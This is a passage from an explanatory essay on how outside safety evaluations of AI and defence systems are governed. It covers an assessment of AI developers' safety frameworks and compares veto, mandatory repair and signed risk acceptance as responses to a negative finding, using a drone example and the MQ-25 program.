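Who controls the text of an outside evaluation is a separate problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI developers in December 2025, using 65 criteria drawn from a proposal made that year and based partly on risk management in aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all 12 companies scored 0% on it.

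The companies did better on allowing outside checks. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on external audit for committing to an audit every year. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, but these covered whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. OpenAI scored 50% for outside checks of its security and safeguards. A company could therefore hold the regular audits it promised and still decide what the public learns from them.

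Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not behaviour, so a score of zero doesn't show that a company has suppressed anything. They acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement, and companies may have changed their policies since. But an evaluator who wants the right to publish can't rely on these policies and should have that right written into the contract before starting work.

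### What can follow a bad finding

A clear report still needs somebody who must respond to it. Koopman's question about what happens after a negative assessment has four possible answers.

| Response | In the drone example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The reviewers or a regulator keep the drone grounded | A written refusal, if the rules require one |
| Mandatory repairs | The developer must stop the drone from landing on copies near a pad | A list of flaws, each with its repair and retest |
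| Accepted risk | A named hospital executive lets flights start with the flaw unrepaired | The executive's name and reasons, with the date and the known risk |
| Nothing | Flights start as planned | None beyond the report itself, if anyone kept it |

Reviewers protect the public most when they can veto a release, but fewer have that power than people often assume. Koopman suggests asking whether a company's safety advisory board can block a release until the company resolves all the board's concerns. OpenAI, one of the AI developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed, lets its board reverse a management decision, but its managers can also decide without the safety advisory group. The Pentagon's test director also has only an advisory role. The director's office, DOT&E, found too little data on the MQ-25, but the Navy still planned to make its production decision in fiscal 2026. DOT&E recommended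 an adequate assessment before the aircraft entered service.

Managers can also avoid a bad finding by skipping the test, since a reviewer can veto only systems that are submitted for review. Staff at the test office told GAO (2026) that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some testing requirements.

A veto doesn't always leave a record, because a developer can ask for an informal opinion, hear that the answer will be no, and withdraw its request before anybody writes a refusal. A list of mandatory repairs leaves a better record, as long as the reviewers, not the developer, decide when to close each item.

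When a system goes into service with a known flaw, a signed acceptance leaves the clearest record. The US rule on autonomous weapons also relies on senior officials' approval. But signing can become routine, especially if the signer can't realistically refuse. The signer should therefore have the authority to stop the launch, and should receive the full report, including any dissent. The acceptance should expire when the software changes significantly, and a regulator should keep a copy that the developer can't alter.

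A sensible rule would combine these responses by letting reviewers or a regulator veto a system with an unrepaired flaw that is likely to kill somebody, and letting a named executive accept smaller risks in writing. In the drone example, the executive would have to sign a statement that a $300 copy of a marker can still bring down an 11 kg drone near a hospital. That statement is much harder to sign than a report of "one area for improvement, which the developer has addressed".
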